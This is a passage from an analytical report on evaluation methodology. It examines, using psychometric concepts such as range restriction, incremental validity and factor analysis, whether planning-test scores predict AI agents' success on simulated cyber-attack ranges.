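PACE reports an average rank correlation of 0.81 between short questions and agent scores. For illustration, we assume that a cyber range is about as closely related to ordinary agent benchmarks as the Exgentic benchmarks are to one another.

| Correlation between ordinary agent tasks and the range | Possible correlation between short questions and the range |
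|---|---|
| 0.32, the lowest in Exgentic | −0.30 to 0.81 |
| 0.85, the highest in Exgentic | 0.38 to 1.00 |

A negative correlation is unlikely in practice, since stronger models tend to do better at most things, but the correlation could still be anywhere from zero to nearly perfect. PACE's 0.81 also comes from a specially chosen mixture of questions, so the correlation for planning questions alone could be lower.

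Evaluators could measure the correlation directly by giving planning tests to every model that attempts a cyber range, with the same harness and token budget for each attack. Of the models in the range results described earlier, only Claude Opus 4.6 also took the planning tests in PACE, which is too few to calculate a correlation. Twenty models would be enough for a first estimate, though a rough one, as calculated earlier.

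## How the choice of models changes the correlation (range restriction)

If evaluators measured the correlation between planning scores and completed attacks, the result would depend on which models they tested. The correlation would probably be high across models ranging from GPT-3.5 to the newest releases, but it could be near zero among the five or six strongest. This effect is called range restriction, and it occurs because the strongest models differ less from one another. It also lowers correlations measured among employees, who are more alike than the applicants they were chosen from.

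### Why a narrower group lowers the correlation

Suppose that across all language models, scores on a planning test correlate at 0.80 with the percentage of an attack that agents complete, and that these percentages have a variance of 100. Squaring 0.80 gives 0.64, so the planning scores account for 64 of the 100 units of variance. The other 36 come from other factors, such as how well a model reads error messages.

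If we keep only models with planning scores similar enough to halve the standard deviation of those scores, the 64 units of variance shrink to 16, because variance is the square of the standard deviation. The other 36 units stay the same, because the remaining models still differ just as much in everything else. Planning scores now account for 16 of 52 units, or 31%, and the correlation is the square root of that, 0.55.

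| Spread of planning scores | Variance that follows planning | Other variance | Correlation | Typical forecast error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 64 | 36 | 0.80 | 6 |
| Half | 16 | 36 | 0.55 | 6 |
| Quarter | 4 | 36 | 0.32 | 6 |

In general, let R be the correlation in the full group, r the correlation in the narrower group, and u the narrower group's standard deviation on the predictor divided by the full group's. Then

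$$r = \frac{uR}{\sqrt{1 + R^2(u^2 - 1)}}$$

The last column of the table shows the typical error of a forecast, which is the square root of the other variance and is 6 points in every row. In the narrow group, the planning test is much worse at ranking the models but just as good at forecasting how much of the attack each one will complete. PACE's predictions for SWE-bench Verified also combined a small error with a modest correlation.

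The formula also works in the other direction. If the correlation among the strongest models is 0.32, adding enough old models to quadruple the spread would raise the correlation to 0.80, even though the test is no better.

### Correcting for a narrow group

Solving the formula for R gives the standard correction, which estimates the correlation in the full group from the one in the narrower group:

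$$R = \frac{r/u}{\sqrt{1 + r^2\left(\frac{1}{u^2} - 1\right)}}$$

With u = 0.67, for example, an observed correlation of 0.30 becomes about 0.42.

The correction assumes that a straight line describes the relationship across the whole range, including the unobserved part. It also assumes that results scatter equally around the line throughout that range, and that the predictor determined which cases were in the narrower group. Dunbar and Linn (1991), in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, illustrated the effect with 5,000 simulated cases that met the first two assumptions and had a correlation of 0.60. Keeping only the half with the highest predictor scores lowered the correlation to 0.40, and the correction raised it back to 0.58.

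They then kept the half with the best performance instead. The correlation fell by about as much, to 0.41, but the best-fitting line also became flatter, so forecasts from it would have been wrong for the full group. The same would happen if developers published attack results only for models that had done well on the attack.

### When something else narrows the group

Employers usually hire on the basis of an interview, an application form and perhaps several tests. If people who interview well also tend to score well on an ability test, hiring by interview narrows the spread of interview performance and, to a lesser extent, the spread of ability. This second effect is called indirect restriction. Restriction is direct when the test under study was the only basis for hiring, which Sackett and colleagues consider exceedingly rare.

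The size of the indirect effect depends mainly on how strongly the test correlates with the method the employer actually used to choose applicants. If an employer hires the top 30% of applicants by a method that correlates at 0.50 with the test, the new employees' test scores still have 90% of the spread of all the applicants' scores.

When the third variable correlates more strongly with the predictor, selecting on it can greatly reduce the correlation between predictor and performance, and the direct formula doesn't fully correct for this. Dunbar and Linn also selected the top half of their simulated cases on a third variable that correlated at 0.90 with the predictor. The correlation between predictor and performance fell from 0.60 to 0.41, and the direct correction raised it only to 0.54. Le and Schmidt (2006), in *Correcting for Indirect Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, likewise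 found in simulations that the direct formula was less accurate than one designed for indirect restriction.

If evaluators know the third variable, z, they can use a formula that includes it:

$$R_{xy} = \frac{r_{xy} + r_{xz}\,r_{yz}\,k}{\sqrt{(1 + r_{xz}^2 k)(1 + r_{yz}^2 k)}}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{u_z^2} - 1$$

Here x is the predictor, y is the criterion, u_z is the narrowing of z, and the lower-case correlations come from the selected group. This correction brought Dunbar and Linn's estimate back to 0.59. Personnel psychologists seldom know z, because it includes the impressions of whoever did the hiring. One of the most accurate alternatives requires the spread of job performance among all applicants, most of whom never did the job. *Range Restriction Corrections in Personnel Selection* (Le, Oh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate that spread.

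### The dispute over employees

These details explain why the estimated validity of ability tests fell from 0.51 to 0.31. The higher figure came from John Hunter's 1983 analysis of the US Employment Service's data. Hunter had no test scores for job applicants, so he pooled employees from all the jobs and used the spread of their scores instead. Within a single job, the average spread was 0.67 times as large.

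In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that corrections of this size were usually far too large. Psychologists had mostly calculated u from studies of applicants, whose employers may have used the test for hiring. They had then applied that u to every study, although most studies tested current staff, who had been hired some other way. Different selection methods seldom correlate above 0.50, so hiring by another method should restrict the test scores of current staff only slightly.

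One of their examples is a European meta-analysis of 120 studies, which had values of u for only 20 of them. Correcting all 120 for restriction and for criterion error raised the average validity from 0.29 to 0.62, although 78% of the studies were of current staff. Some researchers had also calculated u from the share of applicants that employers hired, which assumes that employers selected on the test alone. Data from 174 American colleges show that this can overstate the restriction. On average, the colleges offered places to 62% of applicants, which would imply a u of 0.65 if they had selected only on the SAT, the admission test, but the measured value was about 0.83.

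Sackett and colleagues did not correct for range restriction when they had no sound estimate of it, because they preferred a small underestimate to a large overestimate. The table shows how much this choice matters when the observed correlation is 0.30.

| Basis for u in the Employment Service data | u | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter's analysis | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Salgado and Moscoso's reanalysis | 0.77 | 0.38 |
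| The same, allowing for applicants to one job being more alike than the workforce | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| Later studies with the same procedures | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| No correction | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The two middle values appear in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, by Sackett, Berry and colleagues. Two of the critics they respond to, Deniz Ones and Chockalingam Viswesvaran, argued that ability tests have similar observed validities in studies of applicants and of current staff, so both kinds of sample must be about equally restricted. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, by Cucina and Hayes, cites supporting figures from 1980 of 0.23 for applicants and 0.21 for current staff.

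Sackett and colleagues answer that what matters is whether the employer used the test to decide whom to hire. In the 1984 review by Schmitt and colleagues, the average validity was 0.34 among current staff, 0.30 among applicants hired without regard to the test, and 0.26 among applicants whose employers had used it. This is the order we would expect if Sackett and colleagues are right. But if restriction alone explained the drop from 0.30 to 0.26, u would be about 0.86, so even employers who used the test seem to have narrowed the range of scores only moderately.

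Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, dispute the assumption that the range of test scores among current staff is only slightly restricted. They consider it plausible that the real basis for hiring correlates at 0.90 with the test, and they cite studies in which employers hired three in ten applicants or fewer. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, accept that such cases exist but doubt that they make up most of the studies. They also support correction wherever the necessary information is available.

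Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*. If researchers correct the validity of one selection method but not another, the difference between the two partly reflects the correction. They recommend treating range restriction the same way for every method and checking how much the results depend on the assumptions. Sackett, Berry and colleagues reply in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation* (2025) that most of these concerns have nothing to do with their principle of conservative estimation, which they say is much narrower than the critics suppose.

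Sackett and colleagues have the better case on the size of the correction. The value of 0.67 looks too low given the reanalysis and the later studies, and Cucina and Hayes themselves say that nobody has a solid explanation for it. But the critics are right that leaving out a correction assumes that u equals 1, and that treating methods differently can distort a ranking.

Cucina and Hayes also point out, more importantly for AI models, that the right comparison group depends on how the test is used. State employment offices used it to help unemployed people choose among all kinds of jobs, so the whole workforce was the right group. An employer choosing among 40 applicants for one job needs the correlation among people like those 40. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, found that applicants for the same occupation have become more alike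 over time, which they attribute to rising education. They conclude that corrections based on national norms are too large and that the appropriate correction is now minimal in about 75% of cases. If most applicants are already similar in ability, a low correlation among them shows how little the test helps the employer choose, and it needs no correction.

### Old models and frontier models

Evaluators usually run their most expensive tests on the newest and strongest models, so they select models by general capability. This is indirect range restriction, and it is probably much stronger than among employees. In the work on observational scaling laws, a single dimension accounted for about 80% of the variance in models' benchmark scores. A typical benchmark would therefore correlate with general capability at about 0.9, the square root of 0.80.

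Suppose evaluators select only the top tenth of models by general capability, and scores are roughly normally distributed. Scores on a test that correlates with general capability at 0.5 would keep 89% of their spread, compared with 57% if the correlation were 0.9. Suppose that, across all models, the planning test correlates with general capability at 0.9, and completed attacks correlate at 0.80 with both general capability and planning scores. Among the top tenth, planning scores and completed attacks would correlate at 0.52, and the direct correction would raise this only to 0.73. Sackett and colleagues' reassurance about current staff therefore doesn't apply to a sample of frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

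Sets of models can differ greatly in how widely their abilities vary. On the ability scale that Ge and colleagues estimated for coding agents, all the models together spanned almost nine units, but the 15 strongest spanned only about two. If the standard deviation shrank in the same proportion, a correlation of 0.80 across all the models would fall to about 0.29 among those 15. This estimate is crude because the full range depends only on the strongest and weakest models.

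In the Agent Planning Benchmark, the percentages of correct whole plans and correct next steps correlate at 0.94 across the six models listed earlier, but at only 0.25 among the three strongest, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The correlation drops because whole-plan scores range only from 64% to 75% among these three, compared with 8% to 75% across all six. Three models are too few to estimate the correlation reliably.

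Larger comparisons show the same tendency. In 2024 Yotam Perlitz and colleagues compared more than 40 benchmarks and found that two benchmarks agreed much less about models close together in the rankings than about models spread over the whole range. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) found an average rank correlation of 0.64 between the tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a difficult reasoning benchmark. The correlation fell to 0.48 after the analysis removed the part of each score that model size could predict. So some of the agreement came from comparing large models with small ones, but much of it remained.

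A narrow range of models can also make an ability look unimportant. PACE used few planning questions to predict SWE-bench Verified, and Song and colleagues suggest this was because most of their models could already handle the planning involved. If they had included much weaker models, planning questions might have been among the best predictors. An agent still has to plan to fix a bug, even when planning scores don't show which of 14 good models will fix the most.

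#### Choosing models by their planning scores

Using a test to choose which models to study further puts that test at a disadvantage when it is compared with other tests on those models. In another example from Dunbar and Linn, one test correlates with performance at 0.50 and a second at 0.45. If an employer hires the top 30% of scorers on the first test, the correlations among those hired fall to 0.29 and 0.33, so the first test wrongly appears to be the weaker predictor.

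This could easily happen in AI evaluation. If a developer used a planning test as the lighter test that triggers a full assessment under the European code, only models with high planning scores would attempt the simulated attack. A later study of those models would underestimate how well the planning test predicts success in the attack, and might recommend replacing it with a less predictive test.

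Evaluators can also run a few low-scoring models on the attack, whereas employers can't observe the work of applicants they turned away. Where affordable, these extra runs are better than any correction formula because evaluators can then check the relationship among low scorers instead of assuming it.

### Ceilings and floors

Testing a wider range of models helps only if the models score differently on both tests. A test has a ceiling when many models get nearly everything right, and a floor when many get nearly everything wrong. The invented example below has three older models (P, Q and R), three newer ones, and two planning tests of different difficulty.

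| Model | Easy planning test | Hard planning test | Attacks completed (%) | Average steps (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Q | 70 | 20 | 0 | 6 |
| R | 95 | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| S | 100 | 40 | 10 | 18 |
| T | 100 | 50 | 35 | 24 |
| U | 100 | 60 | 60 | 29 |

Across all six models, scores on the easy test correlate at 0.54 with the percentage of attacks completed. But the older models all complete 0% of their attacks, and the newer ones all score 100 on the easy test. Within each group, one of the two variables is constant, so the correlation is undefined. The 0.54 comes entirely from the difference between the groups, so it would not help anyone decide which of S, T and U is the most dangerous.

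The correction formula can't fix a ceiling effect. Among the newer models u is zero, so the correction would require dividing by zero. Even a partial ceiling violates the formula's assumptions, because it makes the relationship nonlinear and reduces the spread of results near the top. Unlike selection, which leaves some models out of the sample, a ceiling hides differences between models that are still in it.

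Better measurement helps. The hard test in the example correlates at 0.89 with completed attacks and ranks the newer models in the right order. Counting completed steps instead of completed attacks also separates the older models, and raises the correlation with the hard test to 0.99. Real steps vary more in difficulty than these invented ones, so several models might get stuck at the same point and score nearly the same.

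The real tests are close to this example. The best models already solve every sliding puzzle in Cheng and Ling's basic test, and scores on The Last Ones, an attack simulation, rose from the floor to near the ceiling within 2026. A single attack simulation may therefore separate models well for less than a year, and models may reach the ceiling of an easy planning test before that period begins. To measure the correlation at all, evaluators would need planning tests and attack simulations that are both moderately difficult for the same models.

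### Few models, and related ones

Even with well-chosen tests, a correlation from a handful of models is very uncertain. The wide interval given earlier for PACE's correlation of 0.61 on SWE-bench Verified comes from converting r to a scale on which its errors are roughly normal:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

With r = 0.61 and n = 14, Fisher's z is 0.71 with a standard error of 0.30, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.86 for the correlation. Correcting for range restriction would shift this interval but not narrow it. With u = 0.67, treated as known exactly, it would run from 0.18 to 0.93. Narrowing the uncorrected interval to about 0.50 to 0.70 would take roughly 155 models.

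Those would have to be 155 unrelated models, but PACE's 14 come from only eight developers. If models from the same developer were so alike that each developer counted only once, n would be 8 and the interval would run from −0.17 to 0.92. The correct interval is probably between the two calculations, since models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 are related but not identical.

Researchers can check how much one family of models affects a result by recalculating the result without that family. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of translated benchmarks, did this with 29 models from 17 families, repeating each of its seven main comparisons 17 times and leaving out a different family each time. If a correlation nearly disappears without the Claude models, it may mostly reflect how Anthropic's models differ from the others.

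Comparing models in pairs produces many more data points without adding models. PACE's 14 models make 91 pairs, but one unusual model can affect the 13 pairs it appears in. For a similar reason, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) estimated uncertainty by resampling whole models rather than pairs. Evaluators could go further and resample whole model families.

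Random error also reduces reliability more when the models are similar. In the earlier example of five models with true completion rates from 10% to 50%, ten attempts per model gave a reliability of 0.51. If the true rates ran only from 20% to 40%, the reliability would be 0.20, and evaluators would need about 43 attempts per model to reach 0.51.

Adding old models to the sample narrows the confidence interval around the correlation, but it also widens the range of scores. The more precise estimate may therefore describe a different relationship from the one among recent models alone.

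### Matching the models to the question

No single group of models gives the true correlation. The table lists some questions evaluators might ask and the models that would help answer them.

| Question | Models to compare | Most useful result |
|---|---|---|
| Have planning and attack ability risen together over the years? | Several generations, on tests without ceilings or floors | Correlation across all of them |
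| Which of today's strongest models should get the full attack test first? | Only today's strongest models | Rank correlation within that group, uncorrected |
| Do models with low planning scores ever complete the attack? | Every model the planning test would screen, including low scorers | Share of low scorers that succeed |
| How will the next model do? | Older models to fit the line, newer ones to check it | Forecast error in percentage points |
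| Is a model becoming more dangerous during training? | Successive versions of that model | Whether the two scores rise together |

A correlation of 0.80 across five years of models is good evidence that planning and attack abilities both improved over that period. It doesn't show that, of two models released in the same month, the better planner is also the better attacker.

Forecasting how well the next model will do at dangerous tasks is harder than comparing existing models, because its planning score may be higher than any in the data. Adding older models to widen the range doesn't help much, since they mostly add data at low planning scores. If attacks become feasible only once planning passes a certain level, a line fitted to weaker models will underestimate how often stronger ones succeed.

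Finding out whether planning tests give early warning during training requires testing the same model repeatedly as it develops. A correlation across finished models from different developers could arise because some developers spend more on everything. Within one training run, planning might improve early and the ability to use attack tools much later, or not until the developer trains the model to work as an agent. Comparing finished models would not reveal that delay.

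## Whether a planning score adds to what is already known (incremental validity)

A new model usually has scores on public tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge before anyone gives it a planning test. Those scores already predict a good deal, so the planning test is worth running only if it improves the prediction. Psychologists call this improvement incremental validity. A test can predict well by itself and still have almost no incremental validity, because its scores mostly duplicate information in the other scores.

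### How overlap limits the gain

With several predictors, R² is the share of the variance in the criterion that their best weighted sum reproduces. Incremental validity is the increase in R² when a new predictor joins the ones already in use. For two predictors,

$$R^2 = \frac{r_1^2 + r_2^2 - 2\,r_1 r_2 r_{12}}{1 - r_{12}^2}$$

where r₁ and r₂ are their correlations with the criterion and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other.

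Suppose that a general capability index correlates at 0.80 with the percentage of an attack that agents complete, and a planning test correlates with it at 0.75. The index alone gives an R² of 0.640. If the index and the planning test correlate at 0.90, using both gives

$$R^2 = \frac{0.640 + 0.5625 - 2(0.80)(0.75)(0.90)}{1 - 0.81} = \frac{0.1225}{0.19} \approx 0.645$$

The table compares this with an equally valid planning test that overlaps less with the index. The last column assumes that completion percentages have a standard deviation of 10 points.

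| Correlation between index and planning test | R², index alone | R², both | Gain | Typical forecast error, both (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.640 | 0.645 | 0.005 | 5.96 |
| 0.60 | 0.640 | 0.754 | 0.114 | 4.96 |

With the index alone, the typical prediction error is 6 points. Adding the first planning test hardly changes that error, while adding the second reduces it by one point. An evaluator who looked only at validity coefficients would think the two tests were equally good.

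The gain also equals (r₂ − r₁r₁₂)² / (1 − r₁₂²), so it is zero when r₁₂ equals r₂/r₁, here about 0.94. If r₁₂ is higher, the best formula gives planning a negative weight, so a higher planning score lowers the forecast even though better planners complete more of the attack on average.

A small sample can make a worthless test look useful, because adding a predictor never lowers R² on the data used to fit the formula. With 20 models and an R² of 0.64, adding a column of random numbers would raise R² by about 0.02 on average, four times the real gain in the first row. A gain in R² is convincing only if it also appears for models that were not used to fit the formula.

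### What tests add to each other in hiring

Schmidt and Hunter treated general mental ability as the main predictor and rated 18 other methods by how much each added to it. The table gives their figures for six of these methods. The last column shows the gain in R², calculated with the formula above from each method's validity and its correlation with ability.

| Method | Validity alone | Correlation with ability | Validity combined with ability | Gain in R² |
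|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work samples | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| Integrity tests | 0.41 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Assessment centres | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| Biographical questionnaires | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Conscientiousness tests | 0.31 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Integrity tests, which try to identify people likely to steal or otherwise misbehave at work, had lower validity than work samples but added more. Conscientiousness tests had the lowest validity in the table but added about eight times as much as biographical questionnaires.

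These gains are based on a validity of 0.51 for ability itself. Sackett and colleagues lowered that figure to 0.31 and recalculated a combination of six predictors. Besides ability, these were biographical questionnaires, conscientiousness, structured interviews, integrity tests and situational judgement tests, which ask what someone would do in a described work situation.

| | Old estimates | New estimates |
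|---|---|---|
| Validity of all six | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Validity with ability given no weight | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Loss | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Best weight for ability | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Best weight for biographical questionnaires | 0.06 | 0.26 |

Removing ability used to lower R² by 0.22 and now lowers it by about 0.06. Sackett and colleagues also compared all possible combinations of a given number of predictors, and average validity was practically the same with or without ability. General ability had seemed indispensable for decades, partly because a correction was too large. An overestimate of planning's validity could mislead evaluators in the same way.

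The best weight for situational judgement tests was −0.13, although they correlate with performance at 0.26 on their own. Heavy overlap between predictors can produce this kind of reversal. The negative weight doesn't mean that good judgement harms performance. Likewise, a small or negative weight for planning would not mean that agents don't need plans.

#### Narrow abilities

A planning test is meant to measure something narrower than general capability, so the closest question in research on people is whether narrow abilities improve predictions based on general ability. For years the accepted answer was "not much more than g", where g is general mental ability. Nye, Ma and Wee (2022), in *Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, argue that researchers had mostly tested the wrong narrow abilities. Modern test batteries concentrate on verbal, quantitative and spatial skills, the ones most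 closely tied to general ability. In one analysis of the US military entrance exam, all but two of the subtests correlated with the general factor at more than 0.79, and the military has since dropped those two.

Studies of less closely related abilities found larger gains. In one, adding a performance-based test of visual processing, auditory processing and mental speed to a separate measure of general ability raised R² for training results by 0.08 to 0.10. Some of that gain may not be cognitive, because the test also involved physical coordination. In another study, visual processing helped, but every other narrow ability added less than 0.01. In their own meta-analysis, Nye and colleagues also found that the abilities with the least overlap added substantially to predictions of task and training performance.

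Matching a test's content to the job may matter less than expected. Nye and colleagues cite work by Kevin Murphy in which combinations of military subtests with quite different content had very similar validities, because people who did well on one subtest tended to do well on the others. Similarly, a planning test written to resemble a network attack could add little to ordinary benchmarks if the same models do well on both.

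### The general factor in model scores

Researchers use factor analysis to find out how much benchmarks overlap. They start with the correlations between every pair of tests and look for a smaller number of unobserved variables, called factors, that could explain them. A test's loading on a factor describes how closely its scores follow that factor. If a single factor explains the correlations, the correlation between two tests should be about the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at about 0.72.

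*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) is the most useful recent analysis because it tests prediction as well as structure. It covers 12 benchmarks on a public leaderboard, including four that imitate paid work or involve long use of tools. Across the 96 model configurations with complete scores, the average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79. The first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variance, and the standard rule for choosing the number of factors kept only one. The four work and tool-use benchmarks did not form a separate factor.

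Zhu then hid each work benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven:

| Predictors | R² on held-out configurations |
|---|---|
| Release timing and scale | 0.459 |
| Average score on the other benchmarks | 0.771 |
| Three factors | 0.808 |

The three factors beat the simple average by 0.037, and the gain was similar when Zhu counted each underlying model only once. So a test can add predictive information even when factor analysis finds no separate ability behind it, and the lack of a planning factor isn't a reason to rule out a planning test. However, the simple average beat the three factors when the prediction methods were based on decision trees. Those methods fitted the data worse overall, but the reversal suggests that the small gain depends on the prediction method.

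Grouping tests under a sensible label may add nothing to prediction. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 psychological tasks, which they sorted in advance into five groups, such as working memory and cognitive control. They predicted a model's score on one task from the main dimension of the other tasks, then added its scores on tasks from the same group. Scores from these groups did not reliably predict better than scores from random groups of the same size. None of the tasks tested planning, but calling several tests "planning tests" does not show that they share anything useful for prediction.

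Other recent studies also find a dominant factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that one component explained 90% of the variance in five benchmarks across 19 models, compared with the 40–60% typical of human test batteries. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, all of which loaded above 0.76 on the component. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a single capability scale that predicts benchmark scores well, but it acknowledges that one number cannot describe everything a model can do. It cites an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second component, strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, nicknamed "Claudiness". A second component can therefore partly describe the models of one company, in this case Anthropic.

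Zhu's review describes an earlier example of this pattern, a 2024 study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac in which 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73 across 591 models. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues had found three factors in 29 models' scores on 27 tasks, so the number of factors depends on the tests, the models and the rule for counting. Richard Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that scores on many AI safety benchmarks also correlated strongly with general capability.

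In Zhu's data, the first principal component, a summary score similar to a general index, accounts for 79% of the total variance, so a typical benchmark would correlate with it at about 0.89. That is close to the value in the first row of the worked example, where the planning score added 0.005. Unless a planning test is unusual among benchmarks, we should expect it to add very little across a wide range of models.

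A planning score may be able to add more information among recent models. In Krakauer's analysis of four benchmarks, the first component explains 92% of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024. The later group has only four models, so this is weak evidence. Zhu instead removed the effect of release date, which lowered the first factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the interval for this change runs from a 33-point decrease to a 5-point increase. Less overlap among benchmarks would help a planning test add information, but range restriction would probably also lower the test's correlation with attack results.

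### Tests that isolate planning

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, looked for separate abilities within planning itself. They gave 11 open-weight models 1,040 questions from a harder version of ACPBench, the test of single planning inferences. Each model answered directly, then with step-by-step reasoning, then in a harness where it could keep notes in files. The best balance of fit and simplicity came from a model with two abilities, in which the probability of a correct answer is

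$$P = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1) \times \sigma(\theta_2 - b_2), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Each θ is an ability, and each b is how much of that ability the question requires. The two parts are multiplied, so strength in one cannot make up for weakness in the other. If the two parts are 0.9 and 0.3, the chance of a correct answer is 0.27.

The first ability involves judging which actions are possible now and what each would change. The second, which Huang and colleagues call structural enumeration, is working out which situations the actions could ever lead to and what every successful plan must pass through. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but hardly affected the second.

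By Nye and colleagues' reasoning, structural enumeration is the ability more likely to add predictive information, because it seems to rise less with general capability. But Huang and colleagues did not compare either ability with a general index or with agents' results. If nearly every model is bad at structural enumeration, the scores will vary too little to predict much. The largest model whose size Huang and colleagues give has 27 billion parameters, and the pattern might differ in much stronger models. The evidence that there are two separate abilities is also fairly thin, since including the second raised the accuracy of predictions for held-out answers only from 84.7% to 86.1%.

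#### A nearly direct test

Testing whether a planning score adds information requires a general score, a planning score and agents' results for the same models. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) had all three for six models in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, although their agents handled simulated customer service for a shop, not dangerous tasks. They first used each model's score on a benchmark and three measures of task complexity to predict whether each attempt would succeed. They then added scores from short tests of planning, tool coordination and noticing failures. In each round, they fitted the formula to five models and predicted the results of the sixth.

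| Predictors | R² | Chance of ranking a success above a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark and task complexity | 0.152 | 0.734 |
| The same, plus the three short tests | 0.154 | 0.744 |

An increase of 0.002 is negligible. But it came from adding all three short tests together, and the tool test was so unreliable that it may have hidden a contribution from planning. With only six models, the analysis could easily have missed the benefit of a useful planning score.

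The published scores contain a stranger result. Across the six models, the correlation between the planning test and success without extra help is about −0.84, so the better planners did worse as agents:

| Model | Planning test (%) | Agent tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 97 | 0 |
| Qwen Turbo | 95 | 14 |
| GLM-4 Flash | 94 | 8 |
| GLM-4 Air | 94 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 79 | 67 |
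| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 71 | 60 |

Claude Haiku made only 11 of these attempts, but leaving it out changes the correlation only to −0.81. Planning well is unlikely to make an agent worse. The DeepSeek models may have lost marks for blank or badly formatted answers. Under a stricter scoring method that gave such answers no credit, DeepSeek-V4 Pro averaged 28%, but about a quarter of its answers scored at least 80%, so most of the others must have scored close to zero. If formatting explains the correlation, the planning test partly measured whether a model writes a plan in the expected form.

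The same study shows that a planning score can add almost nothing to predictions of which models will succeed, even where having a good plan helps agents. In a separate experiment, agents received either a prewritten plan for the task or the same number of shuffled words from the shop's policies. The plans raised the success rate by 7.2 percentage points (90% interval 1.2 to 13.4), and by 13 points on the more complex tasks.

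### Whether the factor needs an explanation

A dominant factor doesn't prove that models have a single general ability. Krakauer points out that models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and that combining weak early models with strong later ones makes every pair of benchmarks correlate. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that the factors found in earlier studies were mostly proxies for model size. On this view, a general index summarises benchmark scores but doesn't measure an ability that causes them.

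One reply is that if the index predicts which models complete attacks, an evaluator can use it without knowing whether it reflects reasoning ability, training data or the developer's budget. The same is true of a planning score, which could improve the forecast just by being a second measurement of general capability, even if it measured nothing specific to planning. If general capability correlates at 0.84 with attack results, and the index measures it with a reliability of 0.90 and the planning test with 0.70, the index alone would give an R² of 0.635, and both together 0.648. The planning test adds 0.013 only because it helps to average out errors in the index, and several more questions on any other subject might have done the same.

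The reply holds as long as new models resemble the old ones. If developers begin training models on planning puzzles, planning scores may rise without a matching change in the models' ability to attack a network, and a formula fitted to older models would overestimate the danger. Something similar happened when Kokel and colleagues trained a small model on planning questions. An evaluator who knows why a score predicts attacks is more likely to recognise when it will stop predicting them. If the cause is unknown, evaluators need to check the formula regularly against new models.

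The answer also depends on the choice of index. If the index already includes planning benchmarks, a separate planning score will appear to add little. If the index is a single noisy benchmark, as it was for Zhang and colleagues, almost any second test might appear to improve prediction.

### The study that would settle it

No published study has measured what a planning score adds to a forecast of performance on a dangerous task. Measuring this would require giving the same models three cheap tests and then an expensive one.

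- **General index.** This would combine many benchmarks but leave out planning, hacking and agent tasks, so that it doesn't already contain the other scores.
- **Planning test.** The problems would be new, unpublished and hard enough that the best models still make mistakes. Whole plans and recovery from failures would have separate scores, and every model would have a comparable allowance for reasoning.
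- **Short realistic task.** An agent might have to get from one computer to the next in a small practice network, which is a sample of the attack and takes a fraction of the time.
- **Criterion.** The agents would attack at least three larger networks that share no machines or weaknesses with the short task. The score would be the average number of steps completed over ten attempts on each, with the same harness and token budget for every model and the misuse filters switched off.

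The short task matters because a planning test can add a lot to a general index and still be redundant once evaluators have a small sample of the attack. To see how, take the second row of the first example, where the index and the planning test correlate at 0.60. Suppose the short task correlates at 0.85 with the full attack, 0.70 with the index and 0.75 with planning:

| Predictors | R² |
|---|---|
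| Index | 0.640 |
| Index and planning | 0.754 |
| Index and short task | 0.805 |
| All three | 0.821 |

Planning adds 0.114 to the index alone but only 0.016 to the index and short task together. The last two rows are the relevant comparison if evaluators can safely run the short task, and the first two are if they can't, as might be the case for some biological work.

The number of models needed depends on the size of the gain. On the usual assumptions, a study would need about 20 unrelated models to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain of 0.114, about 90 for the gain of 0.016, and nearly 600 for the gain of 0.005 in the first example. A study of 20 models could show that a planning score adds a great deal, but if it found no gain, the score might still add a little.

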